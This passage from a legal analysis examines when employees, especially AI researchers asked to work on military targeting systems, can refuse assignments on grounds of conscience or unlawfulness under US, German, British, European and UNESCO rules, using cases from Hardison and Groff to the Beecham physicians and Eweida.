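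An employee who gets an accommodation does not necessarily get the one she wants. The Postal Service at first let religious objectors refer registrants to another clerk, but later told them to transfer to jobs that did not involve the forms. Alice Lindstrom transferred, while Robert Davis stayed at his window and processed the forms, both under protest. A trial court held that the Postal Service had to let objectors refer registrants to colleagues unless this caused undue hardship.

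The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in *American Postal Workers Union v. Postmaster General* (1986). The court reasoned that a transfer removed the religious conflict completely, and that the clerks disliked it only because they found the new job less attractive. An employer that has removed the conflict must show only that its solution reasonably preserves the employee's pay and other terms, conditions and privileges of employment. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had not considered whether the transfer did so.

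The EEOC (2025) expects employers to try to accommodate an objecting employee in his current job before transferring him. If a pharmacist who objects to dispensing contraceptives can signal to a colleague to serve those customers, the pharmacy should not move him to another position. If a transfer is necessary, it normally must not reduce his pay, responsibility or chances of promotion. But this is guidance, and the Supreme Court held in *Ansonia Board of Education v. Philbrook* (1986) that an employer satisfies Title VII by offering any reasonable accommodation.

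For an AI researcher, the dispute would probably be about what counts as an equivalent job. A researcher moved from the team that trains a company's best model to one that maintains internal tools could keep her salary but lose access to computing power, publications and future share grants. *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) may help her. The Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a discriminatory transfer under Title VII needs to show only some harm to an identifiable term or condition of employment. But *Muldrow* was not an accommodation case, and a court could still decide that losing a more interesting project leaves her status reasonably intact.

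### Undue hardship before and after *Groff*

For almost fifty years, employers had an easy defence because many courts read *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977) to mean that an employer need not bear more than a "de minimis", or trifling, cost. John Ryan, the FBI agent who refused to investigate a pacifist group, lost his case partly because of this test.

Ryan, a Catholic, believed that a 1983 letter by the American bishops forbade him to investigate people who damaged government property as a non-violent protest against war. In *Ryan v. United States Department of Justice* (1991), the Seventh Circuit accepted that he was sincere and that being selective about one's work for religious reasons is a religious practice covered by Title VII. This is a much more generous starting point than *Gillette*, where selectivity defeated the claim.

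Ryan's own conduct damaged his case. A colleague had once taken over a similar investigation for him, and another agent offered to swap assignments this time, but Ryan declined. He never asked to leave the domestic security post that kept causing these conflicts. He proposed only that the FBI stop such investigations, which the judges regarded as capitulation rather than accommodation. The official who dismissed him had considered moving him to different work in another city, since the Peoria office had only five agents. The Seventh Circuit held that the FBI did not have to provide relocation and retraining because they would cost more than a minimal amount. Ryan lost about $500,000 in pension benefits.

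In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the test that had excused the FBI from transferring the agent. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who delivered mail, would not work on Sundays. He moved to a rural station to avoid Sunday shifts, but it later began Sunday deliveries for Amazon, and he eventually resigned under progressive discipline. The justices unanimously held that an employer denying a religious accommodation must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Inconvenience to colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and hostility to religion or to accommodation itself never counts. An employer that finds one solution too costly must also consider others. The Court returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether Groff should win.

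Ryan might still lose today. A court could rely on the swap he refused and on his unwillingness to promise to take similar cases in future. The FBI can also argue more convincingly than a software company that it needs obedience. But the bureau would have to explain concretely why moving one agent was a substantial burden on an organisation of its size.

A large AI company would probably struggle to use the hardship defence against a single objector, because it has many other teams and can usually reassign the task. Hardship is more plausible at a start-up whose only product is targeting software, or on a classified project where a replacement would wait months for a security clearance. The number of objectors also matters, because an employer can easily move one person from a team of forty, but if thirty object, it can point to actual consequences rather than speculative ones.

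Reassignment would not help someone like Sofia Liguori, who objected to Google's contracts rather than her own tasks. An American employee in her position would be asking the company to give up a customer, which is very close to what Ryan asked of the FBI.

A private employee who wants to sue must first file a charge with the EEOC, within 180 days or, in most states, 300. A court can order reinstatement and lost pay. Further compensation and punitive damages together cannot exceed $300,000, even against the largest employers, so they are a weak deterrent to a leading AI company.

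### The national security exception

Section 2000e-2(g) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code limits Title VII rights in sensitive jobs. If a statute or presidential order imposes a national security requirement on a position or on access to the place where the work is done, Title VII does not prevent an employer from refusing to hire, or from discharging, someone who has not met the requirement or no longer meets it. The usual requirement is a security clearance. If the government revokes an engineer's clearance and her employer removes her from a classified post for that reason, she cannot use Title VII to recover the post.

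The exception does not cover all military work, or even all classified work. An engineer who holds a valid clearance and declines one targeting task still meets the security requirement, so her employer must defend its decision under the ordinary rules on accommodation. Its wording also covers only hiring, discharge and referral for employment, not pay cuts or demotions. The engineer faces a greater risk if her objection leads someone to question her clearance, because courts rarely review the government's decision to withdraw one.

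Title VII's ban on retaliation is also of limited use. It protects employees who oppose a practice that Title VII itself makes unlawful or who take part in a discrimination case, so it does not cover campaigning against a Pentagon contract. It may not cover asking for a religious accommodation either. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit held that merely making such a request did not count as opposing discrimination, although the EEOC disagrees.

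### Dismissal against public policy

Employees without a religious claim sometimes turn to state law. Most states let employees sue if their dismissal violated public policy, a rule that mainly protects people who refuse to break the law or who exercise a legal right. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court addressed whether this protection extends to a researcher who considers a project unethical.

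Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho and was the only physician on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some researchers suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed it was unsuitable for the American market, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce later decided to go ahead with the original formula. She told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. She believed she was being demoted, and resigned.

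The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Ortho had dismissed Pierce over the dispute. They recognised a right to sue for dismissal contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy", but held that Pierce had no such claim. She had alleged only that saccharin was controversial, not that it was dangerous. Ortho could not test the drug on people without permission from the Food and Drug Administration, so nobody faced imminent harm. The oath's general promise to do no harm did not specifically forbid laboratory work and paperwork at that stage.

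Under the ruling, a professional may have to refuse work that breaches the recognised ethics of her profession, and a professional code can sometimes express public policy. A code that serves only the profession's interests does not qualify, and neither do the employee's personal morals. Justice Pashman dissented because he thought Pierce deserved a trial. He quoted guidelines for human experiments from the Declaration of Helsinki, the Nuremberg Code and the rules of the American Medical Association. Under several of these, a doctor should stop when she judges the risk excessive. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on them. An employee who relies on a code should therefore identify a specific provision and explain how the work would breach it.

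The majority worried mainly that research would become chaotic if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. But the majority confused refusing to do work with stopping it. Ortho could have protected Pierce's job and given the work to another physician, and it had already taken her off the project. The majority's argument is stronger when the objector is hard to replace, but the judges did not limit it to such cases.

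Most AI engineers would have a weaker case than Pierce did. In their codes, the Association for Computing Machinery tells members to avoid harm and the National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first, but these provisions are about as general as the Hippocratic oath. Most software engineers also have no licence, which makes it harder to argue that the state has adopted their profession's code as public policy. An employer would probably add that the military tests prototypes before using them, much as the Food and Drug Administration had to review loperamide before patients could receive it.

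The New Jersey Supreme Court discussed an earlier case in which United States Steel dismissed a salesman after he told his managers that a new product was defective and dangerous. In 1974 Pennsylvania's highest court rejected his claim, partly because the company had not hired him to make technical judgments. An engineer hired to evaluate a model could respond that such judgments were part of her job. She would still need to identify a law or rule that her employer was violating, and for that she would usually have to rely on the law on unlawful work and whistleblowing.

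*Pierce* remains good law in New Jersey. The state later passed a whistleblower statute, but the law firm Ogletree reports a 2008 ruling that employees can still bring *Pierce* claims and need not have complained to an outside agency. According to LSNJLAW, a legal aid website, these claims are difficult to win, and a violation of personal or moral beliefs is not enough by itself. Courts in other states have disagreed about whether to allow such claims. In 1980 California's highest court let an employee sue after he refused to join an illegal price-fixing scheme, while courts in Alabama and Florida had declined to recognise any such exception to at-will employment.

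### Refusing together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids most private employers from dismissing employees for acting together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not the workplace has a union. The Act excludes government employees, independent contractors, supervisors and managers. A research lead who can discipline staff or responsibly assign their work probably falls outside it.

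The employees' purpose has to concern their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed workers to distribute leaflets on wider political issues, including the minimum wage, but warned that the link to their own jobs can become too weak. A demand that Google stop selling to the Pentagon because of what the Pentagon does abroad is close to that limit and may well be beyond it. A demand that nobody be assigned military work without their consent is much easier to defend as a working condition, because it concerns assignments. American employees would therefore be in a stronger position if they asked for a right to abstain, as DeepMind's British staff have.

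Legal protection also depends on how employees refuse. Seven machinists who walked out of a freezing workshop won their case in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), although they had no union and their employer's rules forbade leaving without permission. But the National Labor Relations Board, which administers the Act, does not protect what it calls a partial strike, in which employees stay at work on full pay and keep refusing some of their duties. This is a serious obstacle for researchers, who usually want to refuse only some of their work. A team that walks out over military assignments has a better claim than one that stays and does everything except the targeting software. However, an employer may permanently replace people who strike for an economic or similar demand.

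Employees can also lose their protection by occupying the employer's property, or by disparaging its products without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute. In a 1953 case, television technicians in North Carolina were negotiating over their contract, but their leaflets attacked the quality of the station's programmes and did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. Engineers who publicly called their company's model unreliable could lose protection for the same reason.

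These rules make it hard to predict how the board would treat Google's dismissals of 2024. On 16 April, employees opposed to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Some occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total. It said it had confirmed that all of them took part in disruptive activity, but the organisers said some were bystanders.

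The dismissed workers filed a charge with the board. Their campaign had asked Google to drop the contract and to stop the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, and the second demand is plainly a workplace matter. Those who refused to leave an executive's office still have a weak case, but any who only supported the protest have a much better one. Under a 1964 Supreme Court decision, an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct during protected activity breaks the law if the misconduct never happened, even if the employer honestly believed it had.

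Microsoft's dismissals began in October 2024. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* describes how Hossam Nasr, who worked on the company's cloud service, helped organise a campaign against its sales to the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed him by telephone the day after he held a vigil on its campus for people killed in Gaza. In April 2025 it dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, who had interrupted a speech at its fiftieth-anniversary event, and in August it dismissed four people after protests that included a sit-in in the office of its president, Brad Smith. Nasr's vigil was the least disruptive of these protests, but mourning the dead of a foreign war is less closely related to working conditions than the complaints about harassment at Google.

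No published board decision appears to have settled whether the Act protected either group, and for most of 2025 the board lacked the quorum needed to decide the question. A worker must file a charge within six months, and she cannot take her employer to court herself if the board's general counsel declines to prosecute. If she wins, she can recover her job and lost pay but not punitive damages.

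### Two engineers and one targeting project

Suppose a company with 3,000 engineers assigns two of them, Ruth and Daniel, to work on a model that ranks possible targets in drone footage, and both refuse. Ruth is a lifelong pacifist. Daniel does not object to military work, but his tests show that the model mistakes one civilian vehicle in twelve for a military one.

Ruth writes to her manager that her conscience forbids her to help kill people and that she will do any other work. This is enough to start a Title VII claim, whether or not she belongs to a church, though if she is secular she runs some risk in courts that define religion narrowly. The company must now look for a way to accommodate her. If it offers her a comparable job on the fraud detection team at the same pay, she will probably have to accept it, even if she would rather stay with her colleagues. If it dismisses her without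 considering any alternative, she has a strong case, because a company of this size can hardly argue that losing one engineer from the project is a substantial burden.

An employee's case for refusing an assignment would be weaker if she were one of only two people who understood the project's camera software and the delivery date was three weeks away. The company might then ask her to train a replacement. If her conscience forbids that too, the company may be able to prove undue hardship, but it would first have to consider other options, such as hiring a contractor or asking the customer for more time.

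Daniel has no right to accommodation. He thinks the model is not good enough, and his manager is entitled to disagree and dismiss him. In New Jersey he would have trouble distinguishing his claim from Pierce's, because the model is still in development and the military has not tested it yet. His position would be much stronger if the manager told him to falsify the error rate, since he would then be refusing to take part in a possible fraud on the government.

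He could persuade eight colleagues to sign a letter about the error rate, but a letter only about product quality might not be protected activity. A letter that also asked the company not to punish engineers who report errors would have a better chance of protection, because it would concern their own treatment at work. If the eight then kept refusing to work on the targeting model while doing all their other work, the board would probably treat this as a partial strike.

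Daniel may also sincerely believe that it is gravely wrong to build a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That moral belief could in principle qualify under the EEOC's standard. But his emails discuss only error rates, and he has told his manager that he would resume work if the rate fell to one in a hundred. A court could easily conclude, as in *Fallon*, that he simply disagrees about the risk. A Catholic colleague who refused the same project because her understanding of just war forbids indiscriminate weapons would probably have a stronger claim, even if she relied on Daniel's test results.

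## Refusing an assignment on grounds of conscience in Europe and in UNESCO's standard

A German employee who refuses a task on grounds of conscience can rely on the constitution, even against a private employer. Article 4(1) of the Basic Law, which protected Major Pfaff, guarantees freedom of conscience alongside freedom of religion. Unlike an American relying on Title VII, the employee therefore need not show that a moral belief resembles a religion. Britain also protects secular beliefs, but its tribunals have given much less protection to people who decline work because of them. A UNESCO standard expressly covers scientists who withdraw from a project, but no court can enforce it.

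### The physicians and the radiation drug

In the 1980s the German subsidiary of Beecham, a British pharmaceutical group, was developing a drug to suppress nausea and vomiting. Its obvious use was for people undergoing cancer treatment, but according to an internal paper, the market would grow significantly if the drug also relieved these symptoms in people with radiation sickness after a nuclear explosion. Physicians in the research department refused to help develop it because they feared that armies would use it to keep irradiated soldiers fighting longer, which would make nuclear war easier to contemplate. The company dismissed them, and they lost in the lower courts.

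On 24 May 1989 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, set aside the decision against the physicians (case 2 AZR 285/88). The judges considered separately whether the physicians had to obey the instruction and whether the company could dismiss them if they did not. American courts tend to treat these two questions together.

An employment contract usually describes a job in general terms, such as "research physician", and the employer fills in the details by giving instructions. German law requires the employer to do this fairly, weighing the employee's interests against its own. The court held that these interests include freedom of conscience. An employer may not assign work that puts an employee in a conflict of conscience the employer could have avoided. Such an instruction is not binding, so the employee can refuse it without breaching the contract.

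The court defined a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person experiences as so binding that he could not act against it without grave distress. The employee has to explain the conflict and connect it to the specific work. Judges examine whether the conflict is real, but not whether his reasons are correct or important enough. The company could not win by arguing that the drug was meant for cancer patients or that a nuclear war was unlikely.

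The court weighed the two sides using three considerations from its 1984 decision about a printer who refused to print advertisements for books that glorified war. It asked whether the employee should have expected the conflict when he signed the contract, whether the employer needed this particular person to do the work, and whether similar conflicts were likely to recur. On the first consideration, a physician who joins a maker of civilian medicines has far less reason to expect military work than an engineer who joins a missile manufacturer.

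An employee who was entitled to refuse can still lose his job. His contract still covers the whole range of work, but he can no longer do part of it. The employer may dismiss him with notice for this reason, without accusing him of misconduct, if it has no other suitable work for him. The judges agreed with the physicians on the principle but sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined whether Beecham had other research for them.

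### What later German cases added

The most detailed restatement is *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), in which the Federal Labour Court considered the dismissal of a Muslim shop assistant at a supermarket. His employer moved him back to the drinks department in 2008 and dismissed him after he refused to stack alcohol. Most Muslims might have disagreed with his reading of Islam, he had stacked alcoholic drinks before, and he was willing to handle products that contained alcohol in chemically altered form. None of this defeated his claim, because the judges believed that the conflict had become serious for him.

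The court also reduced the importance of foreseeability. An employee who could have predicted a conflict may still refuse if his convictions developed later. He normally loses that right only if he knew when he signed the contract that he would be unable to do the work. This would help a researcher who joined an AI laboratory knowing that it might one day sell to armed forces, and later came to oppose such work. If the conflict was foreseeable, however, the employer has to consider only obvious alternative work that it can arrange without much difficulty.

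The employer must prove that no alternative exists, but the employee must say exactly which tasks he cannot do and outline how he could work within the existing organisation. The employer will usually have to offer him a vacant post that it needs to fill, but it may not have to force a colleague to swap. The shop assistant had suggested the bakery and the fruit and vegetable section, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht (Federal Labour Court) sent the case back because nobody had established whether he could work there. For a researcher, "nothing military" would probably be too vague if the company sells one model to many customers. She would do better to list the tasks she refuses, such as labelling strike footage or tuning the model for a weapons contractor.

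Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Urteil vom 22. Oktober 2015*, an employee who persistently refuses work in the mistaken belief that she has a right to refuse can also face dismissal without notice. A cautious objector would ask for different work early and, if possible, get a court ruling before refusing.

A Munich tram driver who objected to an assignment on grounds of conscience lost his lawsuit against his employer, which runs the city's public transport. The employer had covered one tram with camouflage-coloured adhesive advertising for careers in the German armed forces. The driver, whom the state had recognised as a conscientious objector in 1993, and two colleagues told management in January 2025 that they could not drive the tram. When he was assigned to it that May, he radioed the control room, which arranged a swap at the terminus. He then received a reprimand and sued.

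In *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), the Munich Labour Court accepted that driving a tram with a Bundeswehr advertisement caused a pacifist driver real distress, but ruled that he must drive it. The judges considered the advertisement peripheral to a pacifist's conscience, unlike armed service, which they considered central. He had been assigned the tram only once in a year and three quarters. The judges conceded that the company could have managed to keep him off it, but said it would then have to make similar exceptions for all its roughly 5,000 employees, who might object to other advertisements or to repairing the vehicles. An appeal is pending.

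This last argument is the weakest part of the ruling. Only two other drivers had objected, and equal treatment would require the company to accommodate only people with a comparable and credible conflict. The distinction between core and edge is also hard to reconcile with the rule that judges may not assess how weighty a decision of conscience is. The court could answer that it was measuring the interference and not the belief, but it is difficult to measure one without the other. According to junge Welt, the driver's lawyer, Gabriele Heinecke, objected that there is no such thing in constitutional law as a fundamental right that is touched only at the edge.

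Most of the court's reasons would favour an engineer told to write targeting software, because her work would be much closer to the killing and she would do it every day. The ruling is more worrying for people who improve a general-purpose model that an army also uses. A court could treat their conflict of conscience as marginal, like the tram driver's, even if they felt it just as strongly.

Professional scruples do not always count as grounds of conscience. A German doctor refused to assess a job candidate because he might later have to work with her and feared a conflict of interest. The German courts upheld his dismissal, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2008. Austria's highest civil court held in *RS OGH 1991/2/27 9ObA31/91* (1991) that even if employees may refuse work on grounds of conscience, they must feel an inescapable command that grips their whole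 personality. Views about the political order or social justice are not enough.

Such claims are also rare in Germany. Witschen, in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, found it surprising that courts so seldom applied freedom of conscience outside cases about military service, since the constitution guarantees it and does not allow ordinary statutes to limit it. The German rules described here apply to ordinary employment, and Germany's emergency labour law works differently.

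University researchers may have an additional argument, because Germany's constitution separately protects academic freedom. Many German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. In Bavaria, by contrast, universities must cooperate with the armed forces if the state ministry finds, at the forces' request, that national security requires it. That duty falls on the university, and a researcher it assigned to such a project could still invoke her own freedom of conscience.

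### Britain: a protected belief and an unprotected refusal

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers in Great Britain from discriminating because of religion or philosophical belief. It applies to employers of any size from the first day of a job. Compensation has no upper limit, so an employer could owe much more than under Title VII.

The test for a philosophical belief comes from a case about climate change. Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at Grainger, a large property company, which dismissed him in 2008. Grainger said he was redundant. He blamed his belief that climate change is man-made and that people have a moral duty to live in a way that limits it. In November 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this belief could qualify. *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson* requires that a belief:

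- is genuinely held;
- is more than "an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available";
- concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- is sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
- deserves respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

Pacifism passes this test easily. The belief that no machine should ever decide to kill a human being probably does too, even if its holder accepts other weapons. The last condition rarely matters, because a 2021 decision held that it excludes only extreme beliefs comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism.

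The second condition excludes most technical objections. It comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who asked to be excused from hearings that might place children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little research on how such children fared. The appeal tribunal held in 2007 that this was an opinion about the evidence, not a belief. An engineer who thinks a targeting model needs more testing is in the same position. Nicholson also relied on scientific evidence, but he derived from it a moral duty that governed how he lived. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) argued that the judgment did not fully resolve how beliefs relate to scientific evidence. This could still be a problem for an AI researcher whose moral objection depends on error rates.

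A researcher with a protected belief must still show that her employer discriminated against her because of it, as Personnel Today pointed out after *Grainger*. Nicholson's case settled before a tribunal decided why he had lost his job. A company that would dismiss anyone who declined the assignment, for any reason, can argue that it dismissed her for refusing work, not for her belief.

Her better argument is usually indirect discrimination. She would argue that a general rule, such as a requirement that engineers accept whatever their manager assigns, puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but this will be difficult if it could easily have given the task to someone else. Britain does not impose a separate duty to accommodate beliefs, so this is the closest its law comes to the German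 requirement that employers look for other work for the employee. It is less reliable because she may struggle to show a disadvantage to a group if few people share her belief.

In *Dr David Mackereth v The Department for Work and Pensions* (2022), the Employment Appeal Tribunal heard the case of a Christian doctor who had begun training to assess disability benefit claims but would not use transgender claimants' preferred pronouns. The appeal judges thought the first tribunal had applied the *Grainger* test too strictly in deciding that some of his beliefs did not meet it, but they still ruled against him. They accepted that the department had reacted to his refusal rather than his beliefs, and that its policy was a proportionate way to protect people who might be vulnerable.

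The law has since given slightly more protection to conduct that expresses a belief. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that dismissing an employee for expressing a protected belief can be direct discrimination unless the employer objects to how the belief was expressed and responds proportionately. Kristie Higgs had reposted Facebook posts criticising teaching about gender and relationships. A researcher could argue that refusing a project also expresses a belief. But a refusal leaves the employer's work undone, which a Facebook post does not, so a tribunal might well treat it more strictly.

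She could also claim unfair dismissal if she has worked for the company for two years, a requirement that falls to six months in January 2027. The tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her for refusing a lawful instruction, and in many cases the answer would be yes.

### Article 9 and the freedom to resign

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the provision at issue in *Bayatyan*, also applies in the workplace, but for a long time it gave employees very little protection. In 1996 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected the case of a Finnish railway worker, a Seventh-day Adventist who left his shifts at sunset on Fridays. It called his freedom to resign the "ultimate guarantee" of his religious freedom. The following year it reasoned similarly in the case of a British travel agent who would not work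 on Sundays. Under this reasoning, an employer could hardly ever interfere with a researcher's freedom of conscience, because she could always resign.

The European Court of Human Rights abandoned the view that a restriction at work does not interfere with religious freedom if the employee can change jobs in *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013). It held that courts should instead consider that option when they decide whether the restriction was proportionate.

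The case combined four complaints. Nadia Eweida, who checked in passengers for British Airways, wanted to wear a small cross over her uniform. The airline sent her home without pay, offered her office work that did not require a uniform, and changed its dress code a few months later. She won by five votes to two, partly because the airline's quick change showed that the ban had not been very important. The court unanimously rejected the complaint of Shirley Chaplin, a nurse, because her hospital feared that a patient might pull her necklace or that it might touch an open wound.

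The complaints of Lillian Ladele and Gary McFarlane matter more to a researcher because both had refused tasks. Ladele became a registrar of births, deaths and marriages in London before Parliament created civil partnerships for same-sex couples. When her council made all its registrars conduct them, she refused on religious grounds. For a while she swapped duties with colleagues, but two of them complained and the council disciplined her. McFarlane, a counsellor, would not commit himself to giving sex therapy to same-sex couples. Both lost, even though Ladele could not have foreseen the new duty when she took the job. The judges gave the British authorities wide discretion to balance religious freedom against other people's right to equal treatment. Two dissenting judges thought her conscience deserved more protection than an ordinary religious practice and the council could have accommodated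 her.

A researcher who declines to build a weapon does not turn away the public, so the main reason Ladele lost would not apply. A private employer's interest in choosing who does the work looks more like British Airways' interest in its uniform. But governments could cite national security, where the court usually gives them considerable discretion. The court is also reluctant to help people who refuse a central part of their job. In 2020 it rejected the complaint of Ellinor Grimmark, a Swedish midwife whom clinics would not employ because she refused to assist with abortions.

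Article 9 binds states, not companies, so an employee of a private British laboratory cannot sue her employer under it directly. British tribunals must nevertheless interpret the Equality Act consistently with it as far as they can. If they fail to protect her, she can complain to the Strasbourg court that Britain has not adequately secured her rights, but this usually takes years and the damages are small. Eweida received €2,000 for her distress.

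### UNESCO's right to withdraw

UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*, which its General Conference adopted on 13 November 2017, gives researchers "the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates". "Those projects" are ones in which the development of science and technology undermines human welfare, dignity and human rights, or is "dual use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Under the Recommendation, researchers also have the right and the responsibility to express and report their concerns about such projects.

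The recommendation replaced one from 1974, under which researchers could speak freely about the human, social or ecological value of a project and withdraw "in the last resort". The newer text dropped the phrase "in the last resort", so researchers no longer appear to need to exhaust every other remedy first. It also explicitly called withdrawal a right, but tied that right to particular kinds of project, whereas the older text mentioned only "certain projects". This probably restricts AI researchers little, because those kinds include dual-use work and almost any capable AI model is dual use. If anything, the category is too wide, and an employer could reasonably ask whether it lets an engineer abandon ordinary work on image recognition.

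A more serious weakness is that the passage begins with a request that states "seek to encourage conditions" in which researchers have these rights. It does not require employers to do anything, or specify who decides whether a project undermines human welfare, whether a researcher who withdraws keeps her pay, or what happens if her employer has no other work for her. The outcome of the German physicians' case depended on these questions.

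UNESCO recommendations do not bind states as treaties do. The website of IYBSSD 2022, an international year of basic sciences, describes this one as a text that should inspire states but does not have the status of law. Member states must submit a new recommendation to their competent authorities and report on what they have done, but they may decide not to act on it. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

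UNESCO's social science programme has handled formal reporting on the recommendation's progress since 2019 (UNESCO, 2025). The Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *The UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers will transform working conditions* describes proposed indicators of implementation, which draw on work about public engagement, equality awards and research culture. These indicators could show that working conditions in a country's laboratories had improved without showing that anyone there could refuse a weapons project. No country appears to have turned the recommendation's passage on withdrawal into a right researchers can enforce in court.

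Legislatures have nevertheless written narrower rights to refuse. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 provides that nobody with a conscientious objection has a duty to participate in the activities it regulates, including research on human embryos. An Italian law of 1993 lets researchers, technicians and students refuse to take part in animal experiments and protects them from unfavourable consequences. The main difficulty in drafting a similar law for weapons research would be deciding how far it reaches. When the UK Supreme Court interpreted a similar clause on abortion in 2014, it held that "participate" covered hands-on involvement but not supervising other staff. On that reading, an engineer who improved a general-purpose AI model that others later adapted for a missile would have no protection.

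### One objection in Munich and London

Consider an engineer who develops navigation software for drones at a company with 400 employees. She has worked there for three years and has no objection to drones that deliver supplies or find mines. The company assigns her to work on a drone that selects and attacks people without human approval. She refuses because she believes it is wrong to let a machine make that decision.

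An engineer in Munich who objects to working on autonomous weapons should tell her employer exactly which tasks she cannot do and offer to keep working on its other drones. She can object to only some of the work, and the court will not consider whether autonomous weapons might save lives. If the company needs engineers on its mine-clearing project, it will probably have to move her there. If it has converted entirely to autonomous weapons, it can dismiss her with notice. She would have much less protection at a start-up with ten or fewer employees, because Germany's main statute on unfair dismissal does not cover firms that small.

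In London her belief would probably satisfy *Grainger*, but her employer could first argue that it would treat any engineer who refused the work the same way. She would then have to show that the assignment rule disadvantages people who share her belief. If she did, the company would have to explain why it could not move her to the mine-clearing project. She might well win, but the result is harder to predict than in Munich, and a small delay or extra cost could justify the company's decision.

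The UNESCO recommendation describes her situation better than either country's law, but she cannot sue under it anywhere. She could quote it in negotiations or offer it to a tribunal as evidence of accepted scientific ethics, though the tribunal would probably give it little weight. It would be more useful as the basis for a contract clause. If her employer agreed to a clause giving her the right to withdraw and specifying her pay and next assignment, she could enforce it without proving what kind of belief she holds.

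## Refusing work that is unlawful or dangerous, and reporting it

An engineer who objects on grounds of conscience has to show what she believes. If she refuses because the work is illegal or dangerous, she has to show which law it would break or whom it would injure, and her beliefs hardly matter. This helps technical objectors, whom the law on religious accommodation does not cover. But it also denies them the freedom believers have to decide for themselves which work is objectionable. A court will readily rule that an engineer has misread a regulation, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court declined to judge whether Thomas, the Jehovah's Witness, was right to draw the line at tank turrets.

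Federal employees have the clearest right to refuse. Contractor staff at nuclear laboratories have a narrower right, and other private employees depend mainly on state law. Most newer statutes, including those written for AI companies, protect people who report a problem but not those who stop work because of it.

### Federal employees and the right to disobey

American civil servants were traditionally expected to carry out an order and complain afterward, a rule known as "obey first, grieve later". The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made an exception for refusing an order that would require the employee "to violate a law". A 2017 report by the U.S. House of Representatives calls this provision, section 2302(b)(9)(D) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an explicit rejection of the old rule. Since 2012, employees have been able to challenge even a reprimand, a poor rating or a short suspension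 before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals (Federal Times, 2019). They must first complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates such cases.

The term "a law" was narrow, as Timothy Rainey found when he oversaw a contract for the State Department. His supervisor told him to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, forbade giving a contractor such an instruction. His supervisors gave him a negative review and took away his contracting duties, according to Government Executive (2016).

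In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit ruled against Rainey because he had relied on a regulation, and the judges read "a law" to mean a statute. They thought a 2015 Supreme Court decision bound them to that reading. In that case, an air marshal named Robert MacLean had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. A regulation forbade the disclosure, but the Supreme Court used the same narrow reading of "law" to protect him, since only a disclosure "specifically prohibited by law" loses protection.

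*Rainey* would have left weapons researchers with very little right to refuse orders, because most of the detailed limits on their work are in regulations and internal directives. Congress reversed the decision with the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, and the provision now covers an order to violate "a law, rule, or regulation", as Brookings quotes it.

Suppose the Pentagon orders a civilian engineer on its staff to field an autonomous weapon without the senior review that its 2023 directive on such weapons requires. Before 2017, she would have had no claim if she was punished for refusing, but now she can argue that the directive is a "rule". Her argument is reasonable because the board has interpreted that word broadly in cases about disclosures, though no published decision appears to apply that interpretation to weapons policy.

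She also has to be right that the order is unlawful. The neighbouring provision on disclosures protects an employee who "reasonably believes" she is revealing a violation. The provision on refusal does not contain those words, so she could lose her job if she honestly misreads the order.

In an Energy Department case about satellites that detect nuclear explosions, Standley refused to go along with his supervisor's plan to cancel a detection system because he believed a defence statute required the government to maintain it. According to Midpage's summary of *Standley v. MSPB*, his claim failed because he could not show that anyone had ordered him to break the law. The court also found his warnings of danger too speculative to count as protected disclosures. His disagreement over which capability the government should buy was a policy dispute, even if he was right about the system.

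The provision does not cover the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency or several other intelligence agencies. A nationalized AI effort could well place researchers in these agencies, where they would lose this right.

### Contractor staff at the weapons laboratories

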